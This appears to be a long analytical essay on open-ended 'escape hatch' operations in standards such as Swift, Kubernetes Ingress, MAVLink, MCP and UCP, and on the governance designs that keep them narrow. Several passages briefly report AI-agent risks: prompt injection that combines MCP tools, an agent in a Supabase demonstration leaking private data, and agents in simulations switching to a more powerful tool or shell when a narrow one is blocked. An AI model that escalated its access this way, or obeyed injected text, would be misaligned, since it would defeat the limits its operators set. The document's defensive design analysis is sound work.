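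UCP is in a better position than Ingress was, because a private extension has a published schema and a known owner. An agent's maker can read the schema before supporting the extension, and the council can see what a common version would need to replace. But companies can also add requirements outside the extension system. Before CartAI reached the refusal, it had to send the buyer's internet address in a header called `Shopify-Buyer-IP`. It had not found that name in UCP's or Shopify's documentation, and learned it from another forum user.

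### How much people use it

UCP is in use, though nobody has published the number of purchases. According to Google's guide for shops, UCP purchases would appear first in AI Mode in Google Search and in the Gemini apps. By August, Google had announced an expansion to Canada and Australia, with the United Kingdom to follow. Search Engine Journal noted that the August release did not specify whether grocery ordering or hotel booking was available in any AI product.

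Shopify's online shops now advertise the August version, but Shopify hasn't changed which capabilities it supports. An agent therefore can't assume that a shop has the new features just because it advertises the new version. Handa reported more than 500 proposed code changes and over 112 contributors since January. These figures show interest in developing the standard but are weak evidence of how many people shop with it.

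It is also unknown how widely shops use private extensions, but this would be fairly easy to measure. Shops publish their profiles at a fixed public address, so a researcher could collect a large sample and count the extensions whose names don't begin with `dev.ucp`. Repeating the count after each release would show whether shops switch to official extensions once those are available. Profiles don't show how often shops send buyers to a `continue_url`, so the companies that run the agents would have to publish that figure.

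## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each of the seven cases has an escape hatch or leaves room for one. They differ in who can add the hatch, what limits it and how much harm people have documented.

| Case | Form of hatch | Need it served | Who could add it | What limited it | Documented harm | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic data link | free-text field | messages that were missing or hard to find | the standard includes it, and any controller can type | rules, training, software blocks, radio | free text that defeated cockpit automation | stays, beside a longer list of standard messages |
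| Swift | free-format and proprietary messages | message types that did not exist | the standard includes them, and banks agree on the contents | format checks on the outer message only | payment instructions that avoided field checks | stay, with replacements for many uses |
| Kubernetes Ingress | annotations with raw configuration | features the form lacked | developers of each controller | at first very little, later stricter defaults | flaws that exposed every secret in a cluster | the project retired the controller, and snippets returned in another |
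| MAVLink | passthrough to a command shell | debugging and maintenance | developers of flight software | optional signing | a critical flaw, with no known attacks | stays |
| MCP | any general tool on a server | actions that nobody had standardised | anyone who runs a server | user approval, sandboxes | prompt injection that combines tools | about half of downloads |
| Large APIs and databases | code or query tool | fewer tokens, unforeseen questions | the owner of the service | access tokens, sandboxes, database roles | a demonstrated leak of private data | in use, beside tool search |
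| UCP | private extensions, free-form questions | needs outside the official list | any owner of a domain | published schemas, acceptance by both sides | none known | loyalty schemes gained an official extension |

Little of this harm is known to have occurred. The early climb that Boeing warned about was a possibility, and researchers found most of the software flaws by looking for them. Security researchers publish what they find and banks seldom do, so the software cases may look worse by comparison than they are.

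Most of the hatches exist because the standard lacked an action that someone needed. Cloudflare's general tools instead save tokens, and engineers use a drone's command shell to look for faults that nobody could have predicted.

### The long tail of rare actions

An invented example shows why a list of common actions leaves so many tasks unfinished. Suppose people need 1,000 different actions from a type of system and use the r-th most common one in proportion to 1/r, so they use the second action half as often as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as often.

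If the number of calls to each action is proportional to 1/r, where r is the action's rank among 1,000 actions, a standard with the k most common actions covers a share of calls equal to the sum of 1/r for the first k ranks divided by the sum for all 1,000. For 50 actions, these sums are about 4.50 and 7.49, so the standard covers about 60% of calls.

Most tasks take more than one call. If a task takes ten independent calls, the chance that the standard covers all ten is the covered share raised to the tenth power. The last column of the table is based on the milder assumption that the ten calls amount to three independent choices.

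| Standard actions | Calls covered | Tasks covered, ten independent calls | Tasks covered, three independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 200 | 79% | 9% | 48% |
| 500 | 91% | 38% | 75% |

If each task takes ten independent calls, a committee would have to standardise about 925 of the 1,000 actions to cover 90% of tasks, or it could add one general command that covers everything the list leaves out.

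Assuming that calls are independent exaggerates the problem, because common calls tend to occur in the same tasks, and so do rare ones. Someone who looks up an order will probably refund or cancel it next, and all three actions are common. Someone with an unusual job may need several rare actions at once, which concentrates the rare calls in fewer tasks. But however the calls are grouped, a standard that covers 60% of calls can fully cover at most 60% of ten-call tasks.

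Real use can also be more concentrated than 1/r. At Tallinn airport, three kinds of instruction made up 81% of the standard messages that controllers sent, while the top three actions in the example account for only 24%. This may partly explain why controllers there so rarely typed an instruction. But the Tallinn figure leaves out what controllers said by radio, so it probably understates how often rare needs came up.

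The example also shows why a committee stops adding actions. The 51st action would cover 0.26% of calls and the 501st only 0.03%. If each takes about the same effort to define, test and implement, the later ones soon stop being worth the trouble to most members, although a few members still need them.

### Who gains and who pays

The party that needs a missing feature benefits from an escape hatch immediately, while everyone who accepts the standard gradually loses some ability to check the actions they receive. Suppose a vendor saves 300 hours by adding a passthrough command, and 500 receivers each spend two hours confining it. The receivers spend 1,000 hours in total to save the vendor 300, but none of them loses enough to justify spending weeks in a committee to oppose the command.

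The two sides may not be equally able to see the drawbacks. An application team that wrote an Ingress snippet got the setting it wanted the same day, while the cluster's administrator took on a risk to every other team's passwords.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011) observed in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that the party who benefits from a converter between two systems typically pays to develop it, unless a third party builds one to sell. A company that writes a private adapter for an unusual feature therefore bears most of the cost. If it gets a hatch added to the standard instead, it passes part of the cost to others.

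The incentives also make a hatch hard to remove. Its users would immediately notice the loss of something they rely on, while each person who doesn't use it would gain only a little safety. That fits the Kubernetes maintainers' choice in 2021 to let administrators turn snippets off instead of removing the feature.

### Why committees don't simply add the missing action

Committees are slow partly because their members want different things. Farrell and Simcoe model this as a game between two firms, each with its own design. Both firms do better if they adopt the same design than if each keeps its own, but the firm whose design wins gets an extra benefit, perhaps because it can start selling earlier. When the extra benefit is close to zero, the firms can settle the matter in a meeting. As it grows, each firm has more reason to hold out for its own design.

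*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares three ways of settling such a conflict. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone commits to a design. In a market, a firm commits without negotiating and hopes that the others follow. In a mixed system, firms negotiate but may also act alone. In the paper's model, the committee was slower than the market but more likely to reach a common standard, and it did better overall even after the value of speed was included. The mixed system did better than the committee.

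A slot for private extensions resembles the mixed system, because a company can act immediately while the committee keeps talking. This resemblance only partly supports escape hatches, because the model includes only the tradeoff between agreement and delay. It omits the drawback of an extension that nobody else can check.

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) measured the delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. Before a draft can become a standard there, a working group must reach "rough consensus", which means that well over half of its active participants agree. Simcoe's 2010 version of the article covers 3,521 drafts from 1993 to 2003 and analyses the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Those that became standards took 774 days on average. Another 933 drafts, 36% of those analysed, expired without publication.

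Some of that time is ordinary editing and review. To separate it from time spent on conflict, Simcoe used documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards. They go through the same process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them. These documents took 595 days on average.

Simcoe then estimated how commercial each group was from the share of company domains on its mailing list, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point widened the gap between standards and the other documents by 7.8 days. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 points, which adds nearly eight months for a typical standard. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point.

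The effect was largest for standards close to applications, where companies were changing their products fastest. The gap was also about five months wider for drafts with academic or non-profit authors. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, since a large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another.

Shared action standards also tend to be close to applications, and companies often compete over them, so Simcoe's findings give some reason to expect their committees to be slow. But Simcoe did not study escape hatches, and the drafts in the study are more than twenty years old. UCP's councils have moved much faster, adding several official extensions within months.

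Disagreement can also produce a hatch directly. Farrell and Simcoe report that committees sometimes break a deadlock with an incomplete standard that includes "vendor specific options", or with a framework that covers only the parts members agree on. Some members may prefer this outcome, because firms like to keep room to differ where their own technology is strongest. The Ingress path type that leaves matching to each controller may be an example. Adding more actions wouldn't remove a hatch like this, because the members left the gap on purpose.

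### The case for hatches

Engineers have long argued that an interface should let people use what lies beneath it. In *Hints for Computer System Design*, Lampson (1983) advised designers not to "hide power". He was mainly concerned with speed. The Alto, an early personal computer, had a fast disk, and its file system let other programs use nearly the full speed of that disk. Programmers used this to build tools as different as text search and programs for repairing damaged file systems.

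Lampson also warned against generality, for reasons that apply to hatches. He argued that an interface should do one thing well, and should not promise features that only a few users need unless the designer can provide them without penalising everyone else. On the Alto, separate systems for files and for paging memory took about 1,400 lines of code. A later system, Pilot, combined the two in a more general design that took about 11,000 lines and was slower, even for programs that didn't need the generality.

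Of Lampson's examples, Spy is the closest to a safe hatch. It was a monitoring facility on a time-sharing computer at Berkeley that let untrusted users insert their own machine code into the supervisor, the program that controlled the computer. Before installing the code, Spy checked that it had no loops or stray jumps, was not too long, and wrote only to an area reserved for statistics. Users could measure things the designers had not planned for, without risk of breaking the system. By the schema test, Spy was narrow in what it let users change, since the rules fixed where their code could write, but Lampson mentions no limit on what the code could read.

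*The Extensible Web Manifesto* (Eich, Katz, Russell and colleagues, 2013) made a different argument, that general abilities help committees learn what to standardise. It objected to the usual process, in which a committee worked on a browser feature for months or years, browser makers built it, and only then did web developers try it and respond. The manifesto proposed that browsers offer basic, low-level abilities first. Developers would use these to build features in JavaScript, the Web's programming language, and committees would standardise the features that people used.

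The proposal's main attraction is that it makes mistakes easier to undo. Developers can abandon a JavaScript library that turns out badly, but removing a feature that browsers have shipped is difficult and often impossible, according to W3C's *The Extensible Web Manifesto* (2013), an article about the proposal. W3C's *Introducing the Extensible Web Report Card* reports that the proposal influenced how the organisation's Technical Architecture Group reviewed specifications.

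The signers still wanted developers to write more declarative code, which states the desired result and leaves the steps to the browser, but they did not expect it to replace the low-level abilities. *Laying The Groundwork For Extensibility* (Smashing Magazine, 2013), by the manifesto's drafters, says that nearly all features eventually need both forms. If this is right, a general command is a permanent part of a good standard, and designers should plan for it from the start.

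A browser runs a website's JavaScript in a sandbox, and the Extensible Web Manifesto asked for low-level abilities that were "secure and efficient", but Ingress NGINX's snippets had no such protection. The manifesto's argument is therefore a good defence of confined escape hatches, but not of the snippets.

### How often a narrow action took over

If hatches help committees learn, their common uses should gradually become narrow actions. That has happened, or is happening, in five of the seven cases:

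- The FAA is adding clearances with "at" conditions of the kind that a controller typed in Boeing's example.
- Swift has defined ten messages for work that banks did in free-format ones.
- Gateway API has standard fields for some settings that Ingress users put in annotations.
- MAVLink replaced a message for playing tunes, whose format had depended on the circuit board.
- UCP adopted an official loyalty extension.

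MCP has no official list of actions to which a popular tool could be added, and Cloudflare's Code Mode moved in the opposite direction, from specific operations to general tools.

These examples support the argument that hatches show what to standardise, but they give much less support to the hope that a hatch is temporary. In none of the five cases did narrow actions make the general hatch unnecessary. Ingress NGINX's snippets came closest to disappearing, but that was because the whole controller was discontinued, not because narrow fields had replaced them.

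Some uses of an escape hatch become only partly standardized. *Guidance Material for ATS Data Link Services in NAT Airspace* (2009), a guide for flights over the North Atlantic, has a section of "preformatted freetext" messages. One recent addition was an instruction for a crew to leave a stated flight level at or before a stated time. The wording is standard, but cockpit software still doesn't receive the time or level as typed data it can monitor.

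Nobody has published counts of hatch use before and after a replacement in any of these cases, and ATNS said only that it expected typing to fall. The narrow actions may therefore have replaced most uses of a hatch or hardly any. These standards also all have hatches, so we can't tell from them how many others have managed without one.

Committees can learn only from hatches whose contents they can read. Ingress annotations had names, so Alibaba could count and sort them, and ASECNA could collect the phrases that controllers typed. UCP's private extensions should be even easier to study, because each has a published schema. But the formats inside Swift's proprietary messages and MAVLink's tunnels may be known only to the parties that use them, so a committee can learn very little from these messages, even though they save their users as much work as a readable hatch would.

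### Who acts on the contents, and with whose access

The form of a hatch is a poor guide to its danger. Swift's proprietary message and PX4's shell both carry contents that the standard leaves unexamined. But a bank's software handles a proprietary message only in the ways the two banks agreed on, while the shell runs whatever command arrives. The risk depends more on whether a person or a machine acts on the contents, and on what access they have when they do:

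| | Restricted access | Full access to the receiving system |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads it | a note to a bookkeeper who cannot issue refunds | free text to an aircraft's crew |
| A machine executes it | code with an access token for one product's settings | an Ingress NGINX snippet, or a command in PX4's shell |

Free text can be powerful in aviation because it reaches a crew who could fly the aircraft almost anywhere. But pilots can refuse a strange message or question it by radio, and they read messages one at a time, so someone may notice a mistake before it spreads. A shell does none of this, and a short script can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone looks.

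A human reader offers less protection when software acts on part of the same message. In Boeing's example, the crew saw a condition that the aircraft's computer did not pick up. People can also be deceived. For example, a bank clerk might believe a false notice about settlement accounts.

When a machine executes the contents of an escape hatch, it matters whose access they run with. Ingress NGINX ran snippets with the controller's access instead of their author's, so users who wrote snippets gained access that nobody had meant to give them.

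Cloudflare's execute() tool instead uses the permissions that the user granted to the agent. With an administrator's token, it would still belong in the same cell as the snippets. The agent in the Supabase demonstration had similarly broad access to its database.

The most serious flaws in the seven cases involved machines that executed a hatch's contents with broad access, as expected from the table. However, security researchers are also most likely to look for flaws in such machines.

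AI agents make the line between the table's two rows less clear, because an agent can read ordinary language as a clerk does and act on it as quickly as a program. If a bank had an agent answer free-format messages, those messages would move from the top row to the bottom one, though they would look the same to Swift.

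## Which governance designs have kept a standard narrow

In some of the seven cases, an organisation controls the messages that people send under a finished standard. Swift checks messages centrally, aviation authorities set operating rules, and UCP ties extension names to domains and hands unusual purchases to a person. A standards body can also control which operations enter the standard, or remove some later. Designs of this kind have mostly been better at keeping the list of operations short than at keeping each operation narrow.

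### A small core with optional extensions

MCP's maintainers adopted detailed rules for this design in 2026. A change to the core protocol needs a working prototype and a sponsor, usually one of MCP's working groups. The Core Maintainers, who control the specification, then hold a seven-day recorded vote. Model Context Protocol's guidelines require more than half of all Core Maintainers to vote in favour, so a proposal can fail because too few of them vote. The maintainers are cautious because they think it is easy to add features to a widely used protocol but nearly impossible to remove them. They ask people to try new ideas as extensions first.

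*Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) proposed SEP-2133, the framework for these extensions. Like UCP's private extensions, each should have a name based on its author's domain, such as `com.example/websocket-transport`. Development kits must leave extensions off until a developer turns them on. The client and the server each list the extensions they support. If only one of them supports an extension, the one that does must fall back to the core protocol or refuse the request.

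Anyone can publish an unofficial extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) without approval. Official extensions go through experimental, beta and stable stages, according to *MCP Extensions*. To become stable, an extension needs a client and a server that work together and were built by different people, as well as an automated conformance test, called a scenario in MCP.

A core change that affects observable behaviour also needs a conformance scenario before it becomes final. The sponsor checks that every "must" and "should" in the proposal has either a test or a written reason for not having one. Before this rule, tests often arrived late and sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant development kits were based on different interpretations of the specification.

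For removals, Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* sets a minimum wait of twelve months after the release that marks a feature as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days for an active security risk. The July 2026 release deprecated three core features:

| Feature | What it does | What developers should use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | tells a server which folders to work in | tool parameters, resource addresses or server settings |
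| Sampling | lets a server ask the client's language model for a response | a direct connection to a model provider |
| Logging | sends a server's log messages to the client | ordinary error output or a separate monitoring standard |

Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists six deprecated features and no removals under the deprecation policy so far. The maintainers can remove the six in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, but they don't have to. The July 2026 release removed some other parts of the protocol without a waiting period, including the `ping` method and the opening handshake. The maintainers said they did not want such breaking changes to become normal.

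Removing Sampling would make the protocol narrower, because a server can put any request in the prompt it sends to the model. Removing Roots could make it broader, because each server may then define its own parameter for folders in place of the protocol's single message for listing them, and a checker would have to handle each server's version.

A general weakness of MCP's governance design is that its rules on extensions, deprecation and testing apply to the protocol and not to what tools do. A server that offers `run_command` can therefore pass every conformance scenario. The maintainers avoid adding features that developers can build from existing parts, including tools, and the core can stay small because `tools/call` can carry almost anything.

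Optional extensions can also divide the market. Arcade, which sells tools for agents, pointed out that no client has to support any of them, and described the result as an always-changing layer on top of a stable core. It also complained that an extension's name would change with every breaking change. A later rule lets extensions keep their names through breaking changes, so a matching name no longer guarantees compatibility. Experimental and beta extensions should therefore state a revision so that each side can detect a mismatch.

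Tested optional features can work well when the core operations are narrow, as Gateway API shows. MCP's new rules may make its protocol more stable, but they can do little to make tools narrower.

### Open naming without review

A much looser design lets anyone add a field as long as its name follows a pattern. In OpenAPI, a format companies use to describe their web APIs for other software to read, an added field needs no approval if its name begins with "x-".

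Lane (2026), in *Revisiting OpenAPI Extensions Alongside APIs.json*, counted 1,661 different "x-" extensions in 759 vendor namespaces across the API descriptions of more than 1,600 providers. A similar count in 2021 found about fifty, but it covered only fourteen providers, so the two figures don't show how fast the number grew.

OpenAPI only describes operations, so most of its extensions are less dangerous than an extra command would be. But the same naming rule covers both `x-logo`, which supplies a logo for the documentation, and `x-tyk-api-gateway`, which holds the whole configuration of a gateway made by Tyk, much as an Ingress annotation could hold web server configuration.

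Vendors have also solved the same problems several times, as these examples from Lane's list show:

| Purpose | Extensions |
|---|---|
| fetch a long list page by page | `x-ms-pageable`, `x-pagination`, `x-speakeasy-pagination` |
| give readable names to a fixed set of values | `x-ms-enum`, `x-enumNames`, `x-enum-varnames` |
| show sample code | `x-codeSamples`, `x-code-samples` |

A program that pages through every company's results has to recognise every version in the first row, plus any others vendors have invented. Its developers end up writing the same private adapters that a shared standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

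OpenAPI has a public registry where vendors can list their extensions, but registration is optional. Lane (2026), in *Microsoft Documented Its OpenAPI Extensions For A Decade And Never Registered Them*, found none of Microsoft's there. One of them, `x-ms-pageable`, appeared 8,747 times in 543 documents. Microsoft has published thorough definitions, and Lane acknowledged that it could reasonably see the extensions as internal to its own code generator and not want registration to imply a promise of stability. But other companies' tools already read the extensions, so changing them would probably break some of those tools even if Microsoft never promised stability.

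Internet engineers had seen this happen before. In 1975 Brian Harvey suggested that purely local additions to FTP, a protocol for transferring files, should begin with the letter X. The idea spread to email and the Web. Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham (2012), in *Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols*, explained why the supposedly temporary names became permanent. Their argument, applied to an invented email field, goes like this:

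1. A company adds a private field, `X-Urgent`, to its messages.
2. Other companies find it useful and start to read it, and a committee standardises it as `Urgent`.
3. Older programs still recognise only `X-Urgent`, while some new ones recognise only `Urgent`.
4. To work with both groups, developers support both names, and they can never safely drop the old one.

HTTP's specification, for example, told applications to treat the compression names "x-gzip" and "gzip" as equivalent. A program that treats the unstandardised and standardised versions of a field as identical can also bring back a security flaw that reviewers fixed during standardisation.

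The IETF's RFC 6648 (Saint-Andre et al.) accepts private fields, but advises people to choose names on the assumption that any field might later become a standard, and to register them through a simple procedure. Gateway API has since brought back the X prefix for experimental objects, so its users may face a similar migration when one becomes standard.

Open naming shows who added something, at least when the name includes the vendor. It doesn't limit what they add, and it makes private additions so easy that vendors have little reason to agree on shared ones.

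### Closing the extension mechanism

OpenStack's developers decided to stop vendors from adding anything to the interface of Nova, the OpenStack component that creates and manages virtual machines. OpenStack is open-source software for running a cloud, and many companies sell clouds based on it. Vendors had been able to add their own operations to Nova through an extension mechanism, so a program written for one company's cloud might fail on another's.

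In March 2015 the developers were replacing this mechanism with numbered versions of the interface and discussed whether vendors should get their own versions. Byrum (2015), in *[nova] how to handle vendor-specific API microversions?*, quoted both sides. Monty Taylor, who used several clouds every day, argued that vendor additions made life very difficult for users and wrote, "The API is not the place for divergence." Lingxian Kong replied that some vendors had already built features with the old mechanism and would become less competitive without them. Kong also noted that a product had to pass a set of tests to count as OpenStack, which should protect the common operations even if vendors added others.

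Byrum proposed that vendors put their features in a separate API with its own client software. A programmer would then know which calls worked on every OpenStack cloud and which tied the program to one company. Byrum argued that users found this very hard to tell with extensions. Vendors could still offer new features when the common project was too slow, but the project would not help them do so in ways that hurt users.

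Nova introduced the numbered versions, called microversions, in its April 2015 release. A program states the version it wants in each request, and the server follows that version. Each version adds a small change the project has reviewed, and all the changes form a single sequence, so a vendor can't insert its own. The developers removed the old interface's code in 2016 and later removed the code for loading extensions. They also replaced the header `X-OpenStack-Nova-API-Version` with one without "X-", but the server kept accepting both, as Saint-Andre and colleagues would have predicted.

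After that, vendors' main ways to offer a feature were to persuade the project to adopt it, publish a separate API, or use one of the places where Nova still accepted open-ended settings. For example, an administrator can attach name-value pairs called "extra specs" to a size of virtual machine, and the software that runs the machines interprets them. In 2020 a new microversion began to check the values of extra specs with recognised prefixes, but it still accepted unfamiliar prefixes.

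Extra specs are therefore a smaller version of the hatch that the developers had closed. They are less risky than the Ingress annotations because, by default, only administrators can set them. They also can't add operations to the interface, so a program that creates and deletes machines can still rely on the same calls everywhere. Of the designs here, OpenStack's probably comes closest to keeping a large and changing list narrow, although its success depended on one project having authority over the code that most vendors shipped.

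Closing the mechanism causes problems if the project is slow to accept new operations, and it could make later changes harder. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) found that rarely used extension mechanisms often stop working because developers never notice that their software mishandles unfamiliar values. Nova's frequent microversions avoid this problem by giving developers regular practice with new versions.

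Thomson and Pauly also suggest having a few widely used extension points instead of many specialised ones, since heavy use for one purpose keeps a mechanism working for others. Following this advice doesn't require an escape hatch. A single sequence of versions can be a widely used extension point, and each operation added through it can still be narrow.

### Removal by a few powerful implementers

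Browser plug-ins show that companies can remove an escape hatch that a large share of users depend on. A plug-in was a separate program that a web page could use to play video, run a game or show a document. Many plug-ins used NPAPI, an interface from the 1990s that gave them the same access to the computer as the user, so they could bypass the browser's sandbox.

A few browser makers controlled which plug-ins would run. Google announced in September 2013 that Chrome would phase out NPAPI, a plug-in interface. Chrome blocked most NPAPI plug-ins by default from January 2014 but temporarily exempted the most popular ones. Microsoft's Silverlight, which Netflix had used for video, was the most popular, and about 15% of Chrome users had launched it in the month before the announcement. Chrome turned NPAPI off by default in April 2015, although users and companies could turn it back on, and removed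 it in September 2015. Mozilla's Firefox followed in March 2017.

Both browsers made an exception for Adobe's Flash, which was far more widely used. Google reported that about 80% of Chrome's desktop users visited a page with Flash each day in 2014. By July 2017 the figure was 17%. That month, Adobe and the main browser makers announced that Flash would end in 2020. Adobe stopped supporting it on 31 December 2020 and began blocking Flash content on 12 January 2021.

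The browser makers had to provide replacements first. Web standards gained built-in video and audio, three-dimensional graphics, and a way to play copy-protected films. Copy-protected playback still relies on a vendor's closed module, but a page can use that module only to decrypt media. Other additions were general-purpose, including WebAssembly, which lets pages run compiled programs at high speed inside the browser's sandbox. The browser makers thus replaced an unconfined escape hatch with a confined one, as the Extensible Web Manifesto had recommended.

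The long timetable mattered too. Site owners had almost three and a half years' notice before Adobe stopped supporting Flash, while Ingress NGINX users had four months. Even so, many old games and teaching materials stopped working because nobody was left to convert them. Some companies still depend on ActiveX, Microsoft's own plug-in system, which Microsoft has promised to support through a special mode of its Edge browser until at least 2029.

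Thomson and Pauly describe a similar effort in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. Some DNS servers failed when they received messages using an extension called EDNS. Other software worked around the failures by turning the extension off, so the owners of the faulty servers had little reason to fix them. In 2019 the organisations behind major DNS software and services agreed to drop the workaround from a set date, known as DNS Flag Day. The change succeeded, but it took enormous coordination, and most users lost access to a small number of sites whose servers still failed.

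Removal works in these cases because almost everyone reaches the service they want through a few companies' software. MAVLink and MCP have no equivalent, since a drone maker or server owner can keep running the old software without permission. A drawback of concentrated control is that the same companies could remove a feature because it helps a competitor.

### A registry with a high bar

HTTP has kept its list of operations short for more than thirty years. Every request begins with a method, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove something. The official registry contains about forty methods, most of them for specialised uses such as managing shared files, and ordinary websites need only a handful. Anyone who wants to add a method must take a specification through review at the IETF.

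Several of the methods carry information that other software can use. GET means that the sender isn't asking for a change, so a browser can safely repeat a GET request if the connection fails. PUT means that the server should store the enclosed content at a stated address.

POST guarantees much less. The server processes the enclosed content in whatever way the address defines, which could mean adding a comment, transferring money or running a program. MCP's web transport sends each tool call as a POST request, so a calendar lookup and a shell command use the same method. By the schema test, POST is an escape hatch, so the short registry is only partly narrow.

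POST, HTTP's escape hatch, may explain why the HTTP method registry has stayed short. People with a new need have rarely had to ask for a new method, because POST already lets them do what they want. The IETF, which reviews new methods, has therefore faced less pressure to approve them than a committee would face if it controlled the only way to add an action.

Standards bodies can still move some uses of a general operation into a more specific one. The IETF's HTTP working group developed a method called QUERY for requests that carry a long query but don't ask for changes. Developers had been using POST for these, which doesn't mark a request as safe to repeat. MCP's maintainers instead required the tool's name in a header. Servers reject a request if the header and body don't match, so a caller can't get a shell command past a gateway by labelling it as a calendar lookup.

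A low bar for additions also causes problems, as *Design Considerations for Protocol Extensions* (Carpenter, Aboba and Cheshire, 2012) shows with RADIUS, a protocol that network equipment uses to check logins. Its designers set aside a field for vendors' own additions, expecting vendors to use it only where different companies' products did not have to work together. Standards organisations soon used it for their own extensions as well. Values of another field, which could define new commands, went to whoever asked first, so organisations could add commands without any IETF review until the IETF changed the rule.

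But a registry that is too slow also loses control. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who get tired of waiting pick a number that appears to be free, which makes the registry inaccurate and may lead two products to use the same number for different things. They found this surprisingly common with port numbers, which direct Internet traffic to the right program on a computer.

RFC 6709 advises making a protocol no more extensible than it clearly needs to be at the start, and matching the review to the risk. A routine addition that other software can safely ignore may need little review, while one that changes the security model needs a lot. For an action standard, this suggests a quick procedure for narrow actions and a much harder one for any operation that accepts code, a query or unexamined bytes. None of the designs above makes that distinction. HTTP's registry puts general and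 narrow methods through the same process, and the review for Swift's supplementary data registry likewise focuses on who is making a request and what it is for.

### Accepting only part of a standard

A company that deploys a standard can accept only the operations it needs and reject the rest, usually at a gateway in front of its systems, without waiting for a committee. An online shop could accept `refund` and `cancel_order` from agents and refuse `execute`, even if the standard allows it. The FAA's block on free text from pilots is a rule of this kind, and drone makers could similarly block the messages that open a shell.

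This is the most dependable way to limit an escape hatch, because the company enforcing the rule is the one that would suffer from a mistake. It can also work immediately. Its drawbacks depend on what other people's software expects.

Carpenter and colleagues distinguish two ways of restricting a protocol for local use. Making optional requirements compulsory can help different products work together because it leaves developers fewer choices, while dropping requirements can cause failures. A product that lacks an optional feature should still work with products that have it, except for that feature. A shop can therefore refuse an optional extension with little disruption, but refusing a core operation may break callers that follow the standard.

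When many companies choose separately which actions to accept, they may have few in common. Suppose a standard has 40 optional actions, and ten shops each accept 32 of them. If the shops choose at random, the chance that all ten accept a particular action is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so an agent could use only about four of the 40 actions at every shop. If the shops all followed the same published subset, it could use all 32. Real shops would overlap more than in the random case, since most would refuse the same dangerous actions. Still, companies in the same industry can avoid much of this problem by agreeing on a subset, as the banks did with CBPR+.

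It also matters how a receiver must treat an extension it doesn't understand. RADIUS gives a sender no way to mark a vendor's extension as essential, so a receiver may ignore one that contains a security filter and let through traffic that the sender meant to block. L2TP, a protocol for carrying network connections inside other traffic, lets a sender mark its own private extension as mandatory, and a receiver that doesn't understand it must end the connection. A vendor could use this rule to force others to support its extension, although Carpenter and colleagues knew of no vendor that had done so.

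The safest response to an unsupported operation is usually a clear error that names it, because a caller that gets no error may think the operation worked. For AI agents, the error should also list any permitted alternative. Agents sometimes switch to a more powerful tool when a narrow one fails, as Yang and colleagues found in simulations, so blocking an operation at one gateway does little good if the agent also has an unrestricted shell.

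Strict filters can also delay improvements. In internet telephony, some intermediary systems discard fields they don't recognise. Thomson and Pauly note that users behind these systems can't use new features until someone updates the systems. Similarly, a company that permits only known operations will block new narrow actions as well as new escape hatches.

Grease is a technique for keeping protocols flexible. Programs regularly send meaningless reserved values so that developers notice when their software mishandles something new. This helps with accidental failures, but not with a firewall that blocks unknown values on purpose. A company with a strict filter therefore has to review new operations regularly. If reviews take too long, its staff may start looking for a way around the filter.
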